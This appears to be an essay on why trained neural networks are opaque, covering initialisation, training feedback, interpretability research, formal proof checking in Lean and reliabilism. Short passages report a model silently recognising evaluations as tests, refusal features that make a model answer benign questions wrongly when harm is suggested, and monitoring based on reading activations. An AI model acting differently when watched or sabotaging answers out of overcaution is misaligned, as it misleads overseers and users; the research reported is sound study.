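Programs draw a neural network's starting weights at random from a probability distribution, and Stein and Raidl hold that the choice of distribution matters more than the particular numbers drawn. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio compared two distributions that differed only in their parameters. For networks whose neurons used the function tanh, the choice changed the error on test data by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl compare this with ImageNet, the standard contest in image recognition, where the error rate fell by 13.7 percentage points between 2012 and 2017. The comparison is loose, because the errors come from different tasks and a network that makes many mistakes has more room to improve.

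Glorot and Bengio traced some of the trouble to saturated neurons. The tanh function has a slope of 1 at 0 but only about 0.01 at 3, where the curve is almost flat. A weight that feeds a neuron at 3 therefore changes about a hundred times more slowly than it would at 0. If the starting weights push many neurons onto the flat part of the curve, training may become very slow or stop.

In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues reported a network that learned when its starting weights were drawn from one distribution and failed to learn when they were drawn from another. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the starting weights average 0 and have a variance of 0.02, the signal stays about equally strong from layer to layer. If the variance is 0.01, each layer halves the average square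 of the signal, which after 30 layers is about a billionth of its original value. The gradients that guide learning shrink in the same way as the computer works backwards through the layers.

This arithmetic also counts against part of Stein and Raidl's argument. They write that researchers can seldom anticipate, even roughly, how a way of choosing the starting weights will affect training, and that finding the right one is often guesswork. They say researchers lack pragmatic understanding, a notion they take from Lenhard. A scientist has it if she can foresee the characteristic consequences of a model's assumptions without exact calculation and can use that foresight to control what happens. But the two studies they cite gave advice on choosing the distribution, and in the simple case above the right variance follows from the number of inputs. Researchers therefore acquired a good deal of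 the pragmatic understanding they had lacked about starting weights.

The analogy with the logistic map is also imperfect. The map is sensitive to the exact starting value, whereas Stein and Raidl say that the exact starting weights are not the most important factor in training. They concede that whether training counts as sensitive depends on how one defines a small change in the distribution and a large change in the result.

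### Feedback between weights and slopes

In the update rule, the slope for one weight depends on all the others. For example, a network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and train on a single example, x = 1, with the right answer 6. If both weights are 1, the slope for w₁ is −10. If w₂ is 3, the slope for w₁ is −18, although w₁ is the same and the prediction is closer to the right answer. Each update to w₁ also changes the slope for w₂. In a large network, a change to one weight can affect the slopes for a billion others, which then affect that weight's next update.

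Even this tiny network can end up with different weights, depending on where they start. If both weights start at 1 and the steps are small, both end near 2.45. If both start at −1, they end near −2.45, which gives the same product. If both start at 0, both slopes are 0, so the weights never change.

Stein and Raidl compare this feedback to that between predators and prey. Each successful hunt leaves fewer prey, which makes the next hunt less likely to succeed. Scientists usually cannot solve equations that follow every animal, so they turn to computer simulations, which may themselves be opaque. Machine learning researchers don't need a simulation, because they can run the training process itself. The algorithm, settings, data and code describe that process completely, so researchers also avoid the uncertainty a meteorologist may face about whether a forecast failed because of the model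 or the measurements.

Researchers lack a usable theory of how the weights of a realistic network develop, and Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be a reason. Researchers therefore experiment and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl take a list of this approach's pitfalls from Moritz Herrmann and colleagues (2024). An experiment's design often favours the result the researchers want to demonstrate. Most experiments measure only performance, many of the field's concepts lack clear definitions, and the statistical tests rest on assumptions that rarely hold. Other researchers have been unable to reproduce some findings.

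These are mostly faults in how people do research, and better experiments would fix some of them. Feedback may explain why researchers have to rely on experiments, but not why they do them badly.

### Sensitivity to the training data

A network has to be sensitive to its training data to learn different things from different data, but people often cannot foresee how the data will affect it. The perceptron that learned different rules from the same two points, depending on which came first, is a small example. In a larger example from 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy examples (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and then switching to more varied ones. The network's performance on new images depended on whether they started with the easy shapes and on when they switched. Guy Hacohen and Daphna Weinshall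 found in 2019 that the order also affects how fast a network learns.

Stein and Raidl's most striking example comes from Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang. In 2017 they altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. After training with the altered image, the network classified 16 of 30 test images differently. Koh and Liang found the alteration with a method for calculating how a change to one training example will affect particular predictions. Someone using it could therefore foresee the effect, though nobody could have predicted it by looking at the images. They also searched specifically for a harmful alteration, and a random change of the same size would probably have done very little.

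Stein and Raidl also ask whether sensitivity to data prevents general explanations of training. In biology, a generalisation often holds only under certain conditions. Some ants, for example, forage throughout a cool day but pause at noon on a hot one. If an explanation of grokking held for one dataset and failed for the next, theories of training might likewise hold only for particular datasets. Stein and Raidl leave the question open because they know of no study that tests whether such explanations still hold when the data changes.

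### Is some of this opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of machine learning, not from a lack of access or people's cognitive limits. The three properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would change that process. Some sources of opacity may therefore be irreducible, and the hope of reducing opacity in any way other than building interpretable systems from the start "might be a pipe dream".

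Even if the three properties are here to stay, it does not follow that the opacity is. The logistic map is a good counterexample. With r = 4 it is as sensitive to its starting value as ever, but mathematicians have an exact formula for it:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x₀)

The formula explains the sensitivity because each generation doubles the angle, and with it any difference between two starting angles. Someone who knows this understands well why the populations that started at 0.51 and 0.52 drifted apart.

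Stein and Raidl could reply that she still cannot look at 0.51 and guess 0.53049, so she lacks pragmatic understanding. That is true, but their conclusion then depends on a human cognitive limit, which is how much people can foresee without calculating. An agent that could do the calculation at a glance would not lack that understanding. Greif's view that opacity is relative to agents seems right on this point.

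People may also be able to understand training at a coarser level than individual weights. A meteorologist who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next July can still say that July will be warmer than January. Karpathy relies on such coarse regularities when he tests a change on a small model and expects it to help a larger one. Stein and Raidl also recommend looking for the right level of detail. They make a good case that nobody will predict the path of individual weights without running the training, but a much weaker one that training as a whole must stay opaque.

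### What can go wrong in a training run

A network's starting weights and the order of its examples may not be enough to replay its training exactly, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition of 0.4 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

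Real computers keep more digits, but the effect is the same. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order in which they add the parts can vary. Two runs with the same code, data and starting weights may then differ in the last digit of one weight, and feedback spreads the difference to the others. Engineers can force the processors to add in a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Otherwise, a replay may produce a similar but not identical network, and engineers can see what happened in the original run only from stored intermediate weights.

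Hardware faults are harder to anticipate. In a standard 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006. The first fault would probably ruin the calculation at once, so engineers would notice it, while the second does no more harm than rounding. Faults between these extremes are worse because they can damage a network without stopping the run. Training *nanochat* takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the processors got one operation in 10¹⁸ wrong, the run would contain about 40 errors, and nobody could find them by checking operations one at a time.

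Stein and Raidl acknowledge the effects of rounding and hardware but leave them out of their explanation because complexity does not cause them. Creel's run transparency covers these effects as well as the data.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The researchers used a method that turns a network's internal activity into text, and the text kept referring to a user whose first language was not English. This led them to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language. Gradient descent had worked correctly, fitting the model to these examples. A complete record of the training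 run would have contained them among a great many others, but nobody looked for them until the model answered in the wrong language.

### Printing every weight

Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a trained network is fully transparent in one sense, because anyone with the file can inspect all its weights and a computer can carry out every calculation. At 5,000 numbers to a page, GPT-2's weights would fill about 320,000 pages. But Duede writes that, in general, nobody can interpret a network's mathematical description in terms of the subject the network models, or see how its parts work together to produce an output.

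Duede borrows three terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible to the extent that people can make sense of its parts, and fathomable to the extent that a person can immediately grasp how it gets from inputs to outputs. A long linear formula that predicts house prices may be unfathomable as a whole, but it is intelligible because each weight shows how much one feature, such as floor area, adds to the price. A deep network is tractable but, in Duede's view, neither intelligible nor fathomable.

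Duede holds that deep learning lacks both functional and structural transparency, in Creel's terms. Nobody can say how a network's weights realise its high-level rules without knowing what those rules are.

A network small enough to understand shows what someone reading a network's weights would need to find out. It has one input, x, and two neurons. The first neuron multiplies x by 2, the second multiplies it by −0.5, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network then adds half of the first neuron's output to twice the second's. For x = 3, the neurons output 6 and 0, so the network outputs 3. For x = −3, they output 0 and 1.5, and the network again outputs 3. The network computes the absolute value of x, using the first neuron for positive numbers and the second for negative ones. This isn't explicit in the four weights (2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2), but a person can work it out from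 them in a minute.

Creel grants that people can trace how every neuron in a smaller network responds to an input. She writes that it would still be unclear why the network classified an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

Training can also produce a network whose rule anyone can read, such as the perceptron with weights (1, 0). Duede's verdict is therefore better understood as describing what people could read in large networks in 2022, when he wrote. Interpretability researchers have been trying to make more of these networks readable by explaining what happens inside them.

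### How far interpretability has come by late 2026

A finding from Anthropic comes fairly close to structural transparency for one behaviour. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-choice questions to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, the model got only 48.1% right, which is about chance.

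The researchers wanted to know how the network produced the wrong answers. They described its activity in terms of features, which are patterns that stand for something recognisable. Language models also have a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each piece of text draws on earlier pieces. Features that detect harm interacted with features for refusing a request, and together they reduced the attention on the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought the accuracy back to 93%.

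This is more than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and got most of the effect they expected. They can name some of the parts and explain how those parts interact. But the finding covers one behaviour of one model, on questions they chose for their simplicity, and they ask readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

The method that helped to explain the Russian answers is more general and less exact. When a network processes text, the outputs at each layer form a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models, both of which start as copies of the network they are studying. One turns an activation into a short description in English, and the other has to recover the activation from the description alone. The researchers measure how well the pair does by

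1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1.

A high score does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which "rabbit" stood for something else, and the training objective would reward them just the same. To discourage this, the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of text and then penalise the describing model for drifting too far. The descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, one might name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

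One such check used a rhyme. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", the network tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the network's own activation. When they made the added difference large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although this worked only about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that affects what the network writes.

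The method can also reveal information that a network's answers omit. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used it to look for signs that the model was treating a conversation as a test. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, such signs appeared in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of them the model had written nothing to indicate this. The rate for ordinary conversations was 4%, so a result just above 5% means little on its own.

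In Creel's terms, such a description gives partial functional transparency, as LIME does. It indicates what information a network has at a given moment, but not the rule by which the network uses it. The describing model is also as opaque as the network it describes.

One simpler tool for the same purpose is a "lens" that lists the concepts a network represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

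Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is much more optimistic. For years most researchers thought single neurons were hard to interpret because many seemed to have several unrelated functions. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake, because many of the apparently unrelated functions grew out of a single one. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair.

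Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and people do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He calls his view a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on how weak activity is treated and what counts as a single job. The title of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* shows that not everyone is persuaded.

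Goodfire has also published evidence that only some neurons matter at any one time. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by the pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026), reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. The author adds that nobody outside the large laboratories can tell whether the techniques work on those laboratories' models, whose architectures are secret, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

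If Cammarata is right, people can learn what most of a network's parts do, which is much more than Duede's account would lead one to expect. But a person can understand each part without understanding what the parts do together, just as the schoolchild who replaced 48 and 18 by 18 and 12 understood every step but not the algorithm. Gaps in understanding also become more likely as an explanation involves more parts. If it involves 20 neurons, and there is a 90% chance of understanding each one independently of the others, the chance of understanding all of them is about 12%.

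Two of the largest interpretability teams have given up full understanding as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, by breaking networks down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

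Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text has gone better. Reading internal activity is also becoming more necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more of what leads to its answers. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that read internal activity, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

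These decisions do not prove that full understanding is impossible. A team may drop a long project because other work has become more urgent, and Cammarata thinks the prospects have never been better. But the teams know the methods well and had good reason to want the original project to succeed. By late 2026, researchers can explain some behaviours of large networks and read parts of their internal activity, but nobody can state the algorithm that a whole network carries out.

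### Creel's three forms applied twice

| | Learning procedure | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Transparent. Stein and Raidl write the update rule in one line. | Mostly opaque. Nobody can state the whole learned rule, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can describe some of the information it uses. |
| Structural | Transparent to the people who maintain the code. One programmer can read all of *nanochat*. | Opaque as a whole, transparent in places. Goel and colleagues traced one behaviour to interacting features, and Cammarata thinks most neurons have one main job. |
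| Run | Partly transparent. Engineers can store weights, data and logs, but faulty examples escaped notice in the training of Claude Opus 4.6. | Easy to record and hard to interpret. Creel notes that people can trace every neuron's response without learning why the answer came out as it did. |

The last cell needs a qualification for language models, which usually choose each piece of text at random, according to probabilities the network calculates. To reproduce an answer exactly, an engineer needs the random choices as well as the weights and the question.

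Creel's taxonomy has no separate category for learning opacity. A researcher may know the update rule, understand the code and have a full record of a run, which gives her all three of Creel's forms of transparency for the learning procedure. She may still be unable to say why grokking happens, because she lacks a general understanding of what the rule does when a computer applies it many times. Creel invites readers to add further divisions where they help, and machine learning seems to need one here.

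### What developers still know

When people design a network, they know much about it that its weights do not reveal, including its training objective. Karpathy knows that training first adjusts *nanochat*'s weights to predict the next piece of text, because he chose that objective. But designers can't infer from the objective alone which rule the network learned, since very different rules can meet the same objective. The perceptrons with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) both classified their training points perfectly.

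Developers also know the training procedure, in the sense that they can list the steps and repeat them with one thing changed. For example, Karpathy found that a larger batch shortened training, and he didn't need to understand any of the weights to learn this.

Developers know at least roughly where the training data came from and can investigate further. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on evaluating the model's training environments and monitoring its training data. Nobody can read all the text that goes into a large language model, but a company that knows which programs and suppliers produced each part of it can tell where to start looking.

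Finally, developers know the reasons for their major choices. Some reasons explain why a choice works. For example, the arithmetic of signals explains the variance of the starting weights. Other reasons are only that a choice did better in a test, as when Karpathy changed the dataset. Even someone who knows only a reason of this second kind can tell when to reconsider the choice, for example if a better dataset comes along.

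For the Russian answers, the description of the network's activity only suggested where to look. The researchers also needed access to the training examples and had to recognise that translated prompts belonged with translated responses. Without that knowledge, they could have trained the model to answer English questions in English, but would have found it much harder to tell what else the faulty examples had taught it.

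## Opaque processes whose results can be checked

To trace the Russian answers, researchers had to know something about how Anthropic trained the model. People can judge some other products without knowing how they were produced. If a stranger says that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, whether the stranger found them by division or by a lucky guess.

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey describe a larger example in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. It concerns lists of eight digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists that contains no three lists whose digits, in every position, are either all the same or all different. Researchers had a language model write short programs that construct cap sets. They used another program to score these programs, and gave earlier ones back to the model as starting points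 for new attempts. They found a cap set of 512 lists, when the largest previously known had 496.

Nobody can say why the model wrote the winning program as it did, but this hardly matters because the result can be checked directly. For any two of the 512 lists, only one third list would complete the forbidden pattern, so a computer has to check just 130,816 pairs, which takes less than a second. The check proves that a cap set of 512 lists exists, though it does not rule out a larger one.

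People may therefore be able to check a product whose origin is opaque, or unable to check one whose origin is well understood, so the two distinctions give four cases.

| | People understand the design process | People do not understand the design process |
|---|---|---|
| People can read or check the product | Insertion sort that a programmer wrote by hand | An AI-found proof or short algorithm |
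| People can neither read nor fully check the product | *nanochat*, which Karpathy trained with a procedure that he designed | A network trained with a procedure that no human understands |

*nanochat* belongs on the left because Karpathy knows what he chose and at least roughly why, although nobody can follow its training weight by weight. To illustrate the last case, suppose an agent extends his overnight experiments to a year, changing the training procedure and keeping whatever lowers the loss. By the end, the update rule has forty terms, the agent has worked out an order for the training data, and no researcher can explain why either helps. The resulting chatbot is still as hard to interpret as before, and people no longer understand the procedure that trained it.

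Either reading or checking is possible without the other, although they share a row in the table. A programmer can read the humidity cap in the climate model but be unable to check whether it is right, because nobody remembers what it was for. And a computer can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read.

### Discovery and justification

Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists can use opaque networks without lowering their standards. He distinguishes the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. This distinction goes back at least to Hans Reichenbach in 1938. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, and the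 dream is not evidence for or against it.

In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians suspected a link between two ways of describing knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. One description is algebraic and includes a whole number called the signature. The other is geometric and includes quantities such as the volume of the space around the knot. The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there probably was a link. They then measured how strongly the loss responded to each input, and three inputs stood out.

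From these three, the mathematicians constructed a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They found knots that violated the first version of the conjecture, corrected it, and proved that

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) is the volume, inj(K) measures the width of the surrounding space at its narrowest point, and c is the same number for every knot. The signature is therefore about half the slope, and the knot's geometry limits the error.

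The network does not appear in the proof, so the theorem would still be true if someone found that a programming error had produced the 78%. The researchers had measured which inputs mattered, so one might object that the network was not completely opaque. Duede answers that the measurement only saved them time, because they already understood the inputs and could have found the important ones by trying different combinations.

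The network's opacity may still have kept the mathematicians from making other discoveries. Its predictions may depend on other regularities that nobody has extracted, and mathematicians cannot prove a theorem they haven't thought of. But missing a discovery in this way does not lead them to believe anything false.

Duede does not extend this argument to cases where the network's output is itself the finding, for example when a doctor acts on its diagnosis. The doctor has no separate proof that the diagnosis is right. A good score on held-out data gives it some support, but Duede thinks that most disciplines require more.

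### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had already argued about whether a computer can supply the justification too. Appel and Haken reduced the four-colour theorem to a claim about 1,834 graphs, which are networks of points and lines that can represent maps. Their computer ran for more than a month to check that four colours were enough for each. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become an empirical discipline. Drawing on Duede and Davey's account, one can set out his argument in four steps:

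1. Nobody can survey the whole proof, so anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the computer's output.
2. To rely on it, she needs the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
3. That premise is about how machines behave, so only experience can support it.
4. Her knowledge of the theorem therefore depends partly on experience, and not on reason alone.

In 1998 Tyler Burge rejected the second step. A mathematician working on a long proof often relies on her memory of having proved a minor result earlier. She does not test her memory first, and her published proof contains no premise about it. Burge held that she may trust her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it, and that her conclusion rests on the reasoning she remembers. He saw Appel and Haken's computer the same way. It carried out their reasoning, so the theorem rests on that reasoning and needs no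 premise about computers.

Duede and Davey agree, but only because Appel and Haken understood exactly how their program checked each graph. Suppose a neural network had sorted a large collection of other graphs by whether they can be coloured with four colours, every one correctly, and then classified all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as colourable. For Duede and Davey, this would provide strong evidence for the theorem but not mathematical knowledge, because nobody would know what reasoning, if any, the network had used.

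According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object to extending Burge's argument to computer simulations. They point out that nobody trusts a mathematician merely because the rules of mathematics are sound. People want evidence that she applies the rules well, and they should want the same evidence about a machine. This seems right about Appel and Haken's computer too, but Duede and Davey already accept that people have to test a computer before relying on it. They deny only that the tests are part of what supports the theorem. So the disagreement is more about how to classify the knowledge than about what a careful mathematician should do.

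Duede and Davey's conclusion about AI has more practical importance. If an AI system writes out a proof in small formal steps, a separate program can check each step by rules that people understand. People can then know that the theorem is true, even if they don't understand the AI system and the proof is too long for anyone to read. Only the checker has to be transparent. But if the AI system only reports having found a proof, without producing it, people can judge that claim only by the system's track record.

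### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people can write proofs that a computer checks. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 for proving that code is correct.

In September 2026, Lean checked a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions has to stay smooth or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the speed can grow without limit. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards, and gets longer and faster until the equations break down, while the total energy stays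 finite.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Along the way they sent 2.7 million messages, which would take a person about 15 years to read at one message a minute for eight hours a day. Nobody has followed the whole search, but OpenAI knows its broad outline because its staff divided the agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem and passed useful ideas between them.

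The check does not depend on any of this. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts each step of the formal proof only if the rules of its logic allow it. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, and the kernel and the computer are working correctly, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file. The proof must also be complete, because Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing part. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, requires that a solution contain no such gaps and use only three standard axioms.

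It also doesn't matter that an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, translated the proof into Lean, because the kernel would reject a faulty translation of a step, whoever wrote it. The translation took another 17 hours. Cook (2026) estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person.

The kernel cannot reject a faulty translation of the theorem itself. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The convention is reasonable, but someone who forgets it may prove something other than what she meant.

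In January 2026, Lean users in the online discussion *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* found much worse errors in one formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem (Freeman 2026). The statement required a solution to last for an infinite time but recorded its duration as an ordinary real number, which is never infinite. Mirek Olšák needed only a few lines to prove from this that no flow stays smooth forever. The statement also let a solver choose the region in which the equations had to hold, including a region with no points, where any equation holds trivially. Olšák used this to prove that no smooth flow ever breaks down. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, although they would contradict each other if the statement had expressed the intended problem.

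*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* contained similar errors, which have since been corrected. One was in the formal statement of P versus NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes". The error put every yes-or-no problem in NP, so anyone could have proved that P and NP differ by pointing to a problem that no computer can solve at all.

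These errors are a reason to read a formal statement carefully, but they are not evidence against OpenAI's proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, accepts a proof of any one of four statements, and OpenAI proved the two that concern breakdown. A statement is much shorter than its proof, so experts can compare it with the institute's wording. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this comparison the crucial part of verification that people still have to do. Experts can also compare independent formal versions of the statement, as the Dark Energy Survey's scientists did with their two pipelines. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* has its own Lean version of all four statements. Other tools can check that a proof matches a fixed target statement, but Rute (2025) cautions that the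 target may be wrong.

### Correct proofs that people do not understand

People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI to prove a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Lean had verified their proof by August 22. But according to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster called the first AI-written version the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and he apologised for publishing one of the pair's three papers as "AI slop".

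Readers of the Navier–Stokes proof have more help. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is more than 110 pages long, but it includes a physical description of the vortex and an outline of the argument. The proof also builds on an earlier method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that is not well behaved. Their version required an outside force that was not smooth, so specialists who know their work can concentrate on how the new proof avoids needing one.

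Terence Tao had warned of a worse outcome five days before the announcement. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarizes his post as describing a company that runs an enormous search in private and technically solves the problem, while mathematics gains almost nothing. Tao's concern is about process as well as product. Mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can use elsewhere, and failed attempts can teach them where those methods stop working. The 2.7 million messages may contain some of what they would like to learn.

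A proof checker cannot show who deserves credit either. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. This possibility has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, though a historian of mathematics would have to consider it.

### A faster algorithm for minimum spanning trees

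In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that illustrates how people can make an AI's result easier to understand. It finds minimum spanning trees, which are the cheapest ways to connect a set of points. Suppose engineers could build roads between four towns at these costs: A–B for 1, B–C for 2, A–C for 3, C–D for 4 and B–D for 5. The cheapest way to connect all the towns is with A–B, B–C and C–D, for a total of 7.

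For decades, computer scientists looked for a deterministic linear-time algorithm, meaning one that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe a 1995 algorithm that is linear but makes random choices, and one from 2000 that is deterministic but slightly slower than linear. In autumn 2025, notes from the University of Alberta still listed the problem as open. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas of their solution, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

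Anyone can check a single answer without knowing how the algorithm works, by confirming that each unused road costs at least as much as every road on the route that already connects its two ends. A–C costs 3, and the route through B uses roads that cost 1 and 2. B–D costs 5, and the route through C uses roads that cost 2 and 4. The total of 7 is therefore the minimum. But only a proof, not any number of such checks, can establish that the algorithm works for every network or how its running time grows.

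Lean's check would have been enough to show that such a proof is correct. By simplifying the ideas, the three authors also made it easier for other people to understand why the algorithm works. Nobody knows how the model arrived at those ideas, but mathematicians seldom publish that kind of information anyway.

People can also understand an algorithm completely without knowing how fast it is. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic algorithm for spanning trees. They proved that no deterministic algorithm that relies only on comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they did not know how fast their own algorithm was. If the new linear-time algorithm also relies only on comparing costs, theirs has always run in linear time.

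### Computational reliabilism

Most computations come without a proof that the result is right. A climate scientist cannot prove that the sea will rise by 0.44 metres, or follow every step that led to the figure. For such cases, Durán and Formanek base their computational reliabilism on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Under this theory, someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock has a belief that is true by luck but not justified.

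The first premise of computational reliabilism is that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. The second is that she can have evidence of a simulation's reliability without following its steps. If both are true, a simulation can be essentially opaque and still give people good reason to believe its results. Durán and Formanek discuss four sources of evidence:

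- Verification and validation. Scientists test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results agree with measurements.
- Robustness analysis. They build models with different structures and see whether the same result appears in all of them. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, compared a simulation of flu that represents individual Italians with one based on movement between populations.
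- A history of successes and failures with the methods that the simulation uses.
- Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak on its own, because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Goldman did not require people to have any evidence that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect scientists to defend the methods they use to judge a simulation. Those methods have to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

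In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, such as a low error rate. The second is how well a system incorporates sound scientific concepts and theories. The third is how scientists and other communities assess the system and its results, for instance by trying to replicate them.

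Durán illustrates why performance is not enough with a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954 on the same kind of scale as Baldi and colleagues' particle classifiers, where guessing scores 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, it did no better than guessing, which they took as evidence that the first result was genuine. Durán still considers the network unreliable because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these with the distance between a person's eyes.

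A more general objection is that past reliability may not carry over to new conditions. Durán and Formanek write that a process reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. With an opaque system, it is hard to know which similarities matter. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting", so its reliability would carry over only to new messages that resembled the old ones in more than their subject.

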